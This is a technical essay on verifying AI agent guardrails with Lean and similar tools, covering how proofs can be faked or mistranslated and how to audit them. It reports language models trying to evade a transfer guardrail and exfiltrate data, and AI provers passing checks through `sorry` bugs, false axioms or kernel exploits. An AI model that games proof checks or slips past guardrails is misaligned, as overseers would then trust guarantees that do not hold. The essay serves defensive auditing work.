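*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) did similar work for Java. The postcondition `ensures true` passes any verifier because every result satisfies it. Of 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition. For 5.6%, the generator had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications held on most valid examples and rejected most wrong outputs.

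Misu and colleagues show how a mutation score can mislead. An earlier benchmark makes small changes to a program and scores a specification by the share of altered versions that fail verification. For a function that swaps upper and lower case, an exact specification scored 0.94 and an empty one 0.09. The empty one should have scored 0, but the verifier couldn't verify some altered versions for an unrelated reason, and the benchmark credited the specification with detecting those changes. The exact one couldn't reach 1 because two altered versions behaved just like the original. *Spec-Harness* avoids the first problem by counting a wrong output as rejected only if the verifier proves that the specification rules it out.

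The refund gate also has a harmless mutation. The version in the first section begins by denying refunds on unknown orders. If unknown orders have a price of 0, deleting that line changes nothing, because the limit already rules out any positive refund on them. It is therefore no cause for concern if the proof still holds after the deletion.

### The tests applied to "Provably Secure Agent Guardrail"

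Wu and colleagues claim a theorem about whole traces, and they state its conditions openly, so their paper suits these tests well. In their system the agent submits each action as structured data, and fixed code translates it into logic. An SMT solver then examines the formula

C = s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ

where s describes the current state, ⟦j⟧ is the translation of the proposed action j, Φ is the set of safety rules, and ∧ means "and". If some assignment of values makes C true, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system blocks it.

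According to the theorem, if the starting state satisfies Φ and the agent can act only through the monitor, every state in every finite trace satisfies Φ. The proof, which is on paper, is an induction over the trace:

- At the start, human experts have made sure that the state satisfies Φ.
- If the solver finds C unsatisfiable, the system blocks the action. The state doesn't change, so it still satisfies Φ.
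- If the solver finds C satisfiable, the action goes ahead. Wu and colleagues conclude that the new state satisfies Φ because Φ is part of C and because the real action does what its translation describes.

Unfolding the definitions reveals a gap in the last case. Take the refund agent with $50 already refunded on order 17, and suppose the agent asks for another $50. If Φ is the rule refunded ≤ paid, and it applies to the current state, then C is

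refunded = 50 ∧ new_refunded = 100 ∧ refunded ≤ 80.

These conditions are all true together, so the solver finds C satisfiable and the action goes ahead. The new total is $100, which breaks the rule. For the proof to work, Φ must also apply to the new state, and the translation must determine that state completely. If the translation left the amount open, the solver could satisfy C with a refund of $30 while the agent paid out $50.

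The gap is easy to close. The monitor can use the solver to check whether an action could lead to a state that breaks Φ, and allow the action only if it could not. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem in their worked example about money transfers by defining an action as executable only if the state it leads to satisfies all the rules. The inductive step is then immediate, and the theorem reduces to the claim that if a monitor blocks every action whose result would break the rules, the rules are never broken.

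This result isn't vacuous. In the transfer example, the agent starts with no money sent, a daily limit of 500 and a privilege level of 1. One rule keeps the total sent within the limit, and the other requires a limit of 500 unless the agent's privilege level is at least 10. The starting state satisfies both rules. The check allows a transfer of 300 but blocks a second one, which would bring the total to 600. The theorem also passes the "always allow" test, because without the check the second transfer would break the limit.

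Mutating the rules is more revealing. Deleting the rule about privilege levels lets the agent raise its limit to 10,000 and send 9,000. The general proof still holds, unchanged, because Φ stands for whatever rules the designer supplies, so it provides no evidence that those rules are the right ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier proves only that the agent does not violate the stated rules, which does not rule out unsafe behaviour.

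The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the assumptions. The paper calls one of them "Structured Intent Fidelity", but under that name it explains only why the assumption is necessary. The last case of the induction shows that the assumption requires the real action to match the verified logic and have no effects that the formal model leaves out. The refund theorem similarly depends on assumptions about the payment service and the stored totals.

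Much of the rest comes from assuming complete mediation. The theorem's traces include only actions that the monitor has judged, so they exclude any action that bypasses it. Given both assumptions, the solver only has to check that 50 + 50 is more than 80 when it handles a refund.

The paper rightly includes complete mediation in the theorem's statement, lists the protection of the rules against tampering as a separate assumption, and calls its guarantee conditional in the abstract. Readers can therefore tell what to check, which they can't do for some other systems with "provably" in their titles.

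In experiments on the transfer example, Wu and colleagues had language models try to exceed the limit, either by splitting a payment into smaller ones or by raising the limit first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no valid runs. With the five other models, the guardrail judged every run correctly and raised no false alarms. With four of those five, a conventional access-control system without memory judged only half the runs correctly. A language-model judge was right in 43.3% to 100% of runs, depending on the language model.

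Both attacks break a rule that the guardrail contains, so the definition of an executable action already predicts the guardrail's perfect score. The score is evidence that the code implements the definition. In a second case, the language model Kimi K2.5 spent 12 rounds trying to take confidential data out of a simulated company network. It read the database in round 6, but a rule against moving from there to the public internet kept the data inside. The researchers present both scenarios as illustrations, not as measurements of security. Neither measures how often actions are translated unfaithfully, and the assumption that translations are faithful is the one that most needs evidence.

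### How often formal statements are unfaithful

No study yet gives a general rate of unfaithful translation for guardrail policies, but several have measured it in mathematics and programming. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used a version of the negation test in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps that people had marked as error-free in mathematical solutions, and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If a false step becomes a provable theorem, the translator has silently corrected it.

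In one step, 3^x = 5 and therefore 3^(x+2) = 45, which is right because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The altered version had 51 in place of 45. A translator called Kimina turned it into this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the hypothesis, and the false conclusion is provable. Kimina had made x a real number when the step was correct, which allows a solution of about 1.46. The wrong type made the theorem vacuous, and looking for a value of x that satisfies the hypothesis would have exposed the error.

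All four specially trained translators often silently corrected errors in the steps they were given. Goedel, which did best on correct steps, was also the most prone to this on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training a system to produce provable Lean statements teaches it to repair what it should only translate. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often. This method of scoring translators can miss mistakes, since a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

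Feedback from Lean can have the same effect as training. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that helps students check their proofs. Experts judged the Lean translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The slip kept the Lean statement from compiling, so the system revised the statement until the error was gone. A policy translator that works this way could repair a loophole in the formal version of a rule and leave it in the version that staff and software follow.

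Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the gap between statements that compile and statements with the right meaning. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent that used GPT-5.2, search and feedback from Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language-model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The agent's statements compiled 87.2% of the time, and 57.7% were faithful by this measure. (Tolmach and Klaus give 89.5% and 60.5% for the same study.)

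Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but failed the judges' test of meaning. They confirmed 54 as real errors and found the other 13 faithful. By the reviewers' count, nearly a quarter of the 227 statements compiled but had the wrong meaning. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in the number of statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed that test.

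Newer language models do far better. When GPT-5.2 was the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted on a single attempt, against 21% for GPT-5.2. A closer review of the 54 rejected translations from the two newer models found only 4 real errors, and the judge had wrongly rejected most of the others. The best systems may now rarely mistranslate textbook mathematics. A company's refund policy is vaguer than a textbook theorem, so they could mistranslate it more often.

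The judges can be wrong too. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They ran each specification on the site's official tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (25.7%) of 191 that had failed a test.

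A model can solve a programming problem and still write a faulty specification for it. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it solved 153 when asked for ordinary code. The faulty specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

The tests that Agarwal and colleagues used come in four kinds, and a shop can write them for its own gate before anyone attempts a proof. For the contract of the function that decides on refunds, which requires paid and refunded to be at least 0, they could be:

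| What the test checks | Example | The contract should |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition admits valid input | paid 80, refunded 50, amount 30 | Accept it |
| The precondition excludes invalid input | paid 80, refunded −10, amount 30 | Reject it |
| The postcondition permits a right decision | "Allow" for paid 80, refunded 50, amount 30 | Accept it |
| The postcondition rules out a wrong decision | "Allow" for paid 80, refunded 50, amount 50 | Reject it |

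## Checking that the proof has no gaps

The tests in the previous section check only the statement. The proof may still have gaps, because Lean accepts files in which part of a proof is missing or depends on a false assumption that the author added. A reviewer can find most such gaps with a few commands, without understanding the proof.

### The basic audit

Suppose a supplier sends the shop the refund gate with a proof of `limit`. The reviewer can audit it in five steps:

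1. Get the whole project, delete any compiled files that came with it, and rebuild it from source with the command `lake build`. Building runs the author's code, so a reviewer who doesn't trust the author should do this in a sandbox.
2. Confirm that the build includes the file with the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce proofs, has this as a separate step, because a build can succeed without ever touching that file.
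3. Search the source for the word `sorry`.
4. Add the line `#print axioms limit` after the theorem, which makes Lean list every axiom that the proof depends on, directly or through other theorems.
5. Compare the list with Lean's three standard axioms, and treat anything else on it as an assumption that the author has to justify.

`sorry` is a placeholder that lets an author postpone a proof. Lean accepts it as a proof of anything and prints a warning, but the build still succeeds. Suppose the proof of `limit` relies on this lemma, which says that one call can't push the gate's total above the price:

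```
theorem stepSafe (s : State) (c : Call)
    (h : ∀ o, s.refunded o ≤ s.paid o) :
    ∀ o, (step s c).refunded o ≤ (step s c).paid o := by
  sorry
```

Lean's editor still puts its check marks beside `limit`, because the proof of `limit` is complete if the lemma holds. The axiom list exposes the gap:

```
'limit' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx, Quot.sound]
```

Lean turns every `sorry` into the axiom `sorryAx`, so the fourth step finds placeholders even in imported files that the reviewer didn't search.

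The three standard axioms are ordinary mathematics. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat related objects as equal after grouping them. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection known not to be empty. A proof may use any of them or none.

Other axioms can be reasonable, for example a standard assumption about a cryptographic function. But a false one is easy to write:

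```
axiom paidNonneg (s : State) (o : Nat) : 0 ≤ s.paid o
```

This axiom looks like the hypothesis `hp` in `limit`, that no price is negative. However, `hp` is about one state, while the axiom covers every value of type `State`, including one in which order 17 costs −1. Anyone can define that state in Lean, so the axiom leads to a contradiction, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, including `limit` for a gate that always allows. The axiom also doesn't appear in the statement of `limit`, so a reader who checks only that statement would miss it.

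### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A proof can rely on axioms that its author never explicitly declared. The examples in the previous section used `decide`, which has the kernel work out the answer step by step. For long calculations, authors sometimes use `native_decide` instead, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on the correctness of Lean's compiler and all the compiled code involved.

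A proof checker can accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how, in September 2026, the security company got Lean 4.33.1 to accept an invalid proof, only a few lines long, of the theorem. The theorem had been open for more than 350 years, and Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines. The company found the flaw in Lean while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

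Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a string: a logical definition, which theorems are about, and compiled code, which runs. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide`, which relies on the compiled code, proved that it wasn't. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

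The kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. The editor showed its usual check marks, while the axiom list had the three standard entries followed by a fourth whose name included `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Guardrails handle many strings, such as file paths and email addresses, so such a bug could easily affect a proof about a guardrail. However, the Lean Language Reference describes `bv_decide`, an automated routine that also relies on compiled code, as generally trustworthy in honest use. A supplier who uses any native calculation, including `bv_decide`, should still add the compiler to its published list of trusted components. The reviewer should look for axioms with `_native` in the name, which Lean has created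 for each native calculation since version 4.29, or for `Lean.trustCompiler` in older versions.

### When an AI writes the proof

People who leave a `sorry` in a proof usually know about it, but an AI system rewarded for every proof that passes may learn to repeat whatever passes, including a trick that exploits a bug. It could also weaken the statement being proved, as Tolmach and Klaus warn.

*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) is a forum discussion in which Niels Voss lists past failures of Lean's checks. In one case, from April 2025, a reader noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, were false. The proofs relied on a bug in Lean 4.9 that let a failed search command fill the gap with a `sorry` without warning. A text search would have missed this because the word wasn't in the file, but the axiom list would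 have shown `sorryAx`. Rute (2025) cautions that the system may not have been trying to cheat, because the faulty step may have looked legitimate in its reasoning, but the reviewer has to run the same checks either way.

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Practice lags behind this advice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on that code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians Lean.

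### Code that runs during the check

Lean lets authors define their own notation and write programs that build proofs. These features save a lot of work, but a reviewer has to rule out three kinds of abuse.

A file can change what the theorem's text means. If it redefines ≤, the last line of `limit` may look the same but state something trivial. The reviewer should read the statement with all notation expanded, or compare it with a trusted copy.

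A program in the file can also try to add a theorem to Lean's records without passing it through the kernel. A tool called `lean4checker` guards against this by sending the stored proofs through the kernel again.

Finally, such a program can do anything else that the reviewer's account allows, including altering files on the reviewer's computer, after which no result from that computer is reliable.

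The reviewer should also search for `implemented_by` and `extern`, which tell Lean to run different code from the definition the theorems are about. With either one, the shop could have a sound proof about one gate and run another.

In ACL2, a theorem prover built on the programming language Lisp, a file must declare a trust tag before it can use features that might make ACL2 accept false theorems. The user is then responsible for soundness. With a trust tag, someone can redefine enough of the system to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A reviewer should list the tags in a project and everything it imports, and ask for a justification of each one, as for an axiom. The reviewer should do the same for `assume` statements in Dafny and Verus.

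### Keeping the statement away from the prover

The most reliable way to stop an author from changing the statement is for somebody else to write it. Lean's tools for hostile proofs use a challenge file, which contains the definitions and the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```
-- Challenge.lean, written by the shop
-- State, Call, check, gate, step and R as before

theorem limit (s : State)
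    (hp : ∀ o, 0 ≤ s.paid o)
    (h0 : ∀ o, s.refunded o = 0)
    (t : List Call) (o : Nat) :
    R s t o ≤ s.paid o := sorry
```

The supplier, or its AI, returns a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, then checks it. According to the *Comparator* entry on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the tool builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a plain format. It checks that the two statements and every definition they use match, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the solution through the kernel. An AI that can't prove `limit` for the shop's gate therefore can't get past Comparator by changing `gate`.

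SafeVerify is an older, independent tool that makes a similar comparison but works directly on Lean's compiled files. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it allows only the three standard axioms and rejects any proof that uses `native_decide`, but doesn't check for `implemented_by` or `extern`. Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) note that it also trusts any files the solution imports, and that tools of this kind sometimes reject legitimate proofs over tiny differences in how the two files express the same statement.

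The difference in file format mattered in January 2026. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026) presents another bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with only `propext` in its axiom list. The proof used code that runs during the build to give the kernel a malformed number. SafeVerify and `lean4checker` accepted the proof, but Comparator rejected it because exporting the number and reading it back turned it into an ordinary one. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours. A clean axiom list is thus good evidence when the author is honest, but a hostile author can get round it. Rute (2025) had already argued that a secure checker shouldn't rely on `#print axioms`, because the command is part of the user interface and may have bugs of its own.

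Comparator has limits too. The reviewer must not have built the solution earlier on the same computer, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. Comparator also depends on the sandbox being secure. It can't detect a mistake in the challenge itself, so the tests in the previous section have to come first.

A challenge can also leave a definition open for the solver to fill in. If the shop asks an AI to write `gate` as well as the proof, Comparator checks only that the new `gate` has the right name and type, passes the kernel and uses permitted axioms. A gate that denies everything would satisfy `limit`. The companion theorem about legitimate refunds would rule out that gate, but the shop would need a third theorem to rule out a gate that accepts negative amounts. Reservoir recommends a separate check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves definitions open.

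### Bugs in the kernel

All these checks rely on at least one kernel, and kernels have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, Lean's creator, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of type definition, which made it possible to prove any statement. Three days after Kumar's publication, the developers received a small example of the bug and had a fix ready an hour later.

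The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a kernel that another programmer wrote separately in Rust. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had just fixed, and the proof exploited both. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn that Lean's kernel bug worked even against Comparator, and urge people who check hostile proofs to update nanoda as well.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Such cases appeared within weeks. The notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe a kernel bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent used the bug to build two false proofs, and nanoda, an independent checker, rejected both. The same notes describe another false proof that nanoda accepted. A second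 kernel therefore helps, but both kernels can still accept the same false proof.

How much a second kernel helps depends on where it came from. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the bug behind the Collatz proof.

Lean's developers have responded by adding more kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced four in October: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision, and con-ron is a Rust version of it. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, but it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron uses a different compiler, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to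 affect both. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche and con-ron accepted none of them but gave no verdict on three. Nine of the 36 programs tested accepted at least one invalid proof, though none of those nine is among the five that ship with Lean. The test uses known kinds of invalid proof, so a perfect score is weaker evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs.

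For a proof as simple as the refund gate's, an honest author is very unlikely to run into a kernel bug. For instance, only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the Collatz bug. If an AI wrote the proof, though, checking it with several kernels is worthwhile and takes little time. The shop can do this with `lake comparator --paranoid`, and con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's huge library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. The shop should record which version of Lean accepted the proof and run the check again whenever a new release fixes a soundness bug.

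## Connecting the proof to the code that runs

Even if every kernel accepts the proof of `limit`, the theorem is only about definitions in a Lean file. The shop's live gate might be a Rust program that reads a database, serves dozens of chats at once and waits several seconds for the payment service. To apply the theorem to that program, the shop needs an implementation specification, which describes exactly how the real system behaves, and a good reason to believe that the program matches the formal model.

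### What an implementation specification must fix

Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs share. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the computer can run out of memory, which operations happen in a single step, and whether one operation can start before another finishes. A proof about the refund agent requires similar decisions.

The specification has to define every tool and every argument. In the formal model, `amount` is a whole number of dollars, but the real tool may accept 1.99. The adapter is the code that turns real tool calls and system state into the facts the gate reads. If it drops the cents, the gate counts a $1.99 refund as $1. After eighty of these refunds, the gate's total is $80, but the customer has received $159.20. Counting in cents throughout solves this. The shop should also build the payment request from the values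 that the gate checked. If it forwards the agent's original text and that text contains two amounts, the gate might read one while the payment service reads the other.

It also has to specify where the facts come from and how old they may be. Many databases keep copies that lag slightly behind the original. A gate that reads its running total from such a copy can wrongly approve a refund because the copy doesn't yet include the previous one.

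Errors need a defined result too. If the database doesn't respond, the gate should deny the call. If the payment service doesn't respond, the money may or may not have gone out, so the shop can't safely record the refund as either paid or failed.

Finally, the specification has to state which operations may overlap.

### Two refunds at once

The threat model dealt with simultaneous refunds by putting a lock around the gate's check and update. This works because the gate counts a refund as soon as it allows it. The disadvantage is that a customer whose payment fails can't try again. A programmer might fix that by updating the total only after the payment service confirms the payment. Two $50 refunds on order 17 could then go like this:

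| Time | Chat A | Chat B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Requests $50; 0 + 50 ≤ 80, so the gate allows it | | $0 |
| 1 s | Waits for the payment service | Requests $50; 0 + 50 ≤ 80, so the gate allows it | $0 |
| 3 s | Payment confirmed | Waits for the payment service | $50 |
| 4 s | | Payment confirmed | $100 |

A lock around the check doesn't help, because the total stays out of date until chat A's payment finishes. As before, `limit` can't reveal the race, because its formal model treats each call as a single step.

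The solution is a reservation. The gate sets the money aside before it sends the payment, and each of the following updates runs under the lock:

```
on refund(order, amount):
    if order not in paid or amount <= 0:                         deny
    if settled[order] + reserved[order] + amount > paid[order]:  deny
    reserved[order] = reserved[order] + amount
    allow, and send the payment after releasing the lock

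when the payment service reports success:
    reserved[order] = reserved[order] - amount
    settled[order]  = settled[order] + amount

when it reports a final failure:
    reserved[order] = reserved[order] - amount

when it does not answer:
    keep the reservation and ask a person to find out what happened
```

Chat B's request now fails the check, because chat A has already reserved $50 and $50 + $50 is more than $80. The problem would return if the gate released the reservation when the payment service didn't answer, because the service might have paid the $50 even though its reply was lost. The gate would then allow another $50.

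The theorem has to change as well. `limit` adds up the refunds that the gate allows, but the gate may now allow $80, see the payment fail, and correctly allow $80 again. The allowed refunds come to $160 although the customer has received only $80. The property should therefore be about money. Write M(t, o) for the total that the payment service has paid on order o during trace t. The new specification is:

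for every trace t and every order o, M(t, o) ≤ paid[o].

The proof shows that, after every step, each payment made so far belongs to a refund that the gate counts as reserved or settled, and the total of reserved and settled refunds is at most the price. Only a new reservation can raise that total, and the gate checks the limit first. A successful payment moves the amount from the reserved table to the settled table, a final failure lowers the total, and a missing answer changes nothing. The proof assumes that the payment service pays each request at most once and that a payment it reports as failed never goes through later.

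LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues' system, uses reservations too. It records one before a tool runs and afterwards records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. If the outcome is unknown, the operation keeps its reservation and any quota it used, and LeanGuard doesn't retry it automatically.

### Running the verified definition

Because Lean is also a programming language, the server can call the same `gate` function that the theorem describes. This avoids having a second program that could differ from the formal model. The shop still has to trust Lean's compiler, and the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that compiled code can differ from the definition it came from.

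The shop also has to trust the code around the function. The blog kirancodes.me describes a crash in lean-zip, a ZIP program written in Lean. The proofs cover the compression and decompression code, but not the code that reads the archive's list of contents. A 156-byte file that listed several exabytes of data crashed the program, which tried to reserve that much memory without first checking the file's size. A crash in a gate is harmless only if the system blocks tool calls while the gate is down.

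### Translating the source code

A company that already has a gate in Rust can translate it into Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes the steps. A tool called Charon turns the Rust code into an intermediate language, and Aeneas turns that into Lean functions. In Rust, the decision part of the gate could be:

```
fn refund(refunded: &mut i64, paid: i64, amount: i64) -> bool {
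    if amount <= 0 { return false; }
    let total = *refunded + amount;
    if total > paid { return false; }
    *refunded = total;
    true
}
```

The `&mut` lets the function change the caller's running total. Lean functions can't change anything, so Aeneas has the translated function take the old total and return the new one along with the decision. In simplified form:

```
def refund (refunded paid amount : I64) : Result (Bool × I64) :=
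  if amount ≤ 0 then ok (false, refunded)
  else do
    let total ← refunded + amount
    if total > paid then ok (false, refunded)
    else ok (true, total)
```

`Result` has three cases: `ok` for a normal return, `fail` for a crash, and `div` for a function that never finishes.

The translation exposes a bug that doesn't appear in the earlier formal model. That model's `Int` type has no largest number, but a 64-bit integer can't exceed about 9.2 quintillion. Suppose the agent has already refunded $50 on order 17 and then requests a refund of the largest possible amount. In a release build with Rust's default settings, the sum is too large to fit and wraps round to a huge negative number, which is below 80, so the gate allows the refund. With `Int`, the gate denies the same call, and `limit` remains true. In the Aeneas version, the addition returns `fail`, so the shop would discover the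 bug when it tried to prove that the function never fails. Replacing the comparison with `amount > paid - *refunded` fixes the bug, because the subtraction always fits when the refunded total is between zero and the price.

*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) explains why theorems about the translation should also hold for the Rust code. Aeneas relies on rules that Rust's borrow checker enforces, such as one that stops other code from changing a value while a function has exclusive use of it. Researchers have proved that Aeneas's mathematical model of Rust correctly describes how programs that follow these rules use memory.

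This makes the borrow checker part of the trusted computing base. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found a five-line program, written entirely in safe Rust, that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler had accepted such code for more than seven years. A gate is unlikely to contain this pattern by chance. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find mistakes that ordinary testing tools miss.

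According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, raw pointers or some other ways of sharing mutable data, so engineers have to hand-write formal models of functions that use these features. Aeneas could therefore cover the refund gate's arithmetic, but the lock and the two overlapping chats would need a separate formal model.

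Another option is to rewrite code that the translator can't handle. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes doing this for a function in Plonky3, a cryptography library, and calls the new version equivalent to the production code. The theorem is about the new version, so their equivalence needs its own proof or tests.

A translator can also be wrong. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* notes that researchers found some kinds of Rust code behaved differently after translation by Hax, another translator. The project therefore used Hax only for simple functions with a fixed limit on every loop. Tolmach and Klaus still prefer mechanical translators to language models for this job, because correcting a translation rule fixes every program that uses it.

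### Refinement

Refinement is a proof that the formal model allows everything the running code can do. Suppose the real gate keeps one database row per refund and adds up the rows instead of storing a running total. The designer first defines the database as matching the formal model when `refunded` for each order equals the sum of that order's rows. They then prove that the starting database matches the model's starting state, and that every step of the program has a matching step in the model, with the same call, the same decision and a matching result. By induction, every run of the program matches a trace of the model, so `limit` applies to the program too.

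Such a proof can reveal problems outside the gate's own code. For example, the shop may have a nightly job that moves old refunds to an archive. The job lowers the sum of the rows, but no step in the formal model lowers `refunded`. The refinement proof would therefore fail, exposing a real bug that could let customers get a second refund on old orders.

Designers often use a looser form of refinement in which the program may also deny calls that the formal model allows, for instance while the database is down. Only the safety theorem then carries over to the program, as with a stricter policy.

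The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification describes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C. At that ratio, a gate of 100 lines would need about 2,300 lines of proof, which a small team could write even without AI.

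Anyone relying on a proof about C code must also trust the compiler, unless it has been verified too. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, verified it by proving that it translates each construct of the language correctly and then extending the result to whole programs by induction.

### Proofs about compiled code

One can also avoid trusting the compiler by proving theorems about the machine code it produces. Writing these proofs by hand is extremely laborious, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows that AI can now write them for existing software. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

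The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass the input to the library. The team automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved them for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this means each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all.

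OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says Anthropic's work on verifying existing software with AI produced about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. The proof attempts also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing with OSS-Fuzz had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is good evidence that proof finds errors that random testing doesn't.

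The theorems cover RISC-V machine code running in a formal model of the processor and of Linux. Compiling the same library for a different processor produces different machine code, which needs its own proof. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover threads, dynamic linking (loading parts of a program while it runs) or hardware faults. Two refunds in separate threads could therefore still interfere with each other.

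Proving that the gate never crashes is much weaker than proving that it never allows too much, because a gate that allows every refund could also run without crashing. The shop could use a no-crash proof for the code that reads incoming requests, where memory errors might let an attacker take over the gate, but it would still need `limit` for the decisions. The same method can prove more than the absence of crashes. Claude also used it to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

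### Differential testing

In differential testing, a program runs the formal model and the real code on the same inputs and compares the results. Cedar's developers chose this approach because they wanted production code in Rust that is easy to use and maintain. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), they write a readable formal model in Lean, prove theorems about it, and use random tests to compare it with the Rust code. They also test the Rust code directly for some properties that have no counterpart in the model or no proof yet. The developers found subtle bugs before release through both the proofs and the tests.

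The developers designed the generator of test inputs carefully, and its design matters more than the number of tests. Suppose the generator for the refund gate picks 64-bit amounts at random. Half of them are negative or zero, and nearly all the others are far above any price. The formal model and the Rust program would agree on millions of calls because both denied them. To find the overflow bug after a $50 refund, the generator would have to pick one of 50 amounts among 2^64. A better generator uses real order numbers, runs long sequences of refunds on the same order, and often picks amounts just below, at and just above the limit, as well as the largest and smallest integers. Even then, the shop needs separate tests for overlapping calls, because a generator that sends one call at a time can't trigger a race.

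Proof and testing can also cover different parts of the same link. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal account of the language. Python's developers never wrote a formal definition, so the team also compared the interpreter with CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. According to OpenNET, the two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. That leaves roughly 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. A company that ran its Python policies on this interpreter would need to check that no policy depends on one of these cases.

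### When an AI writes the formal model

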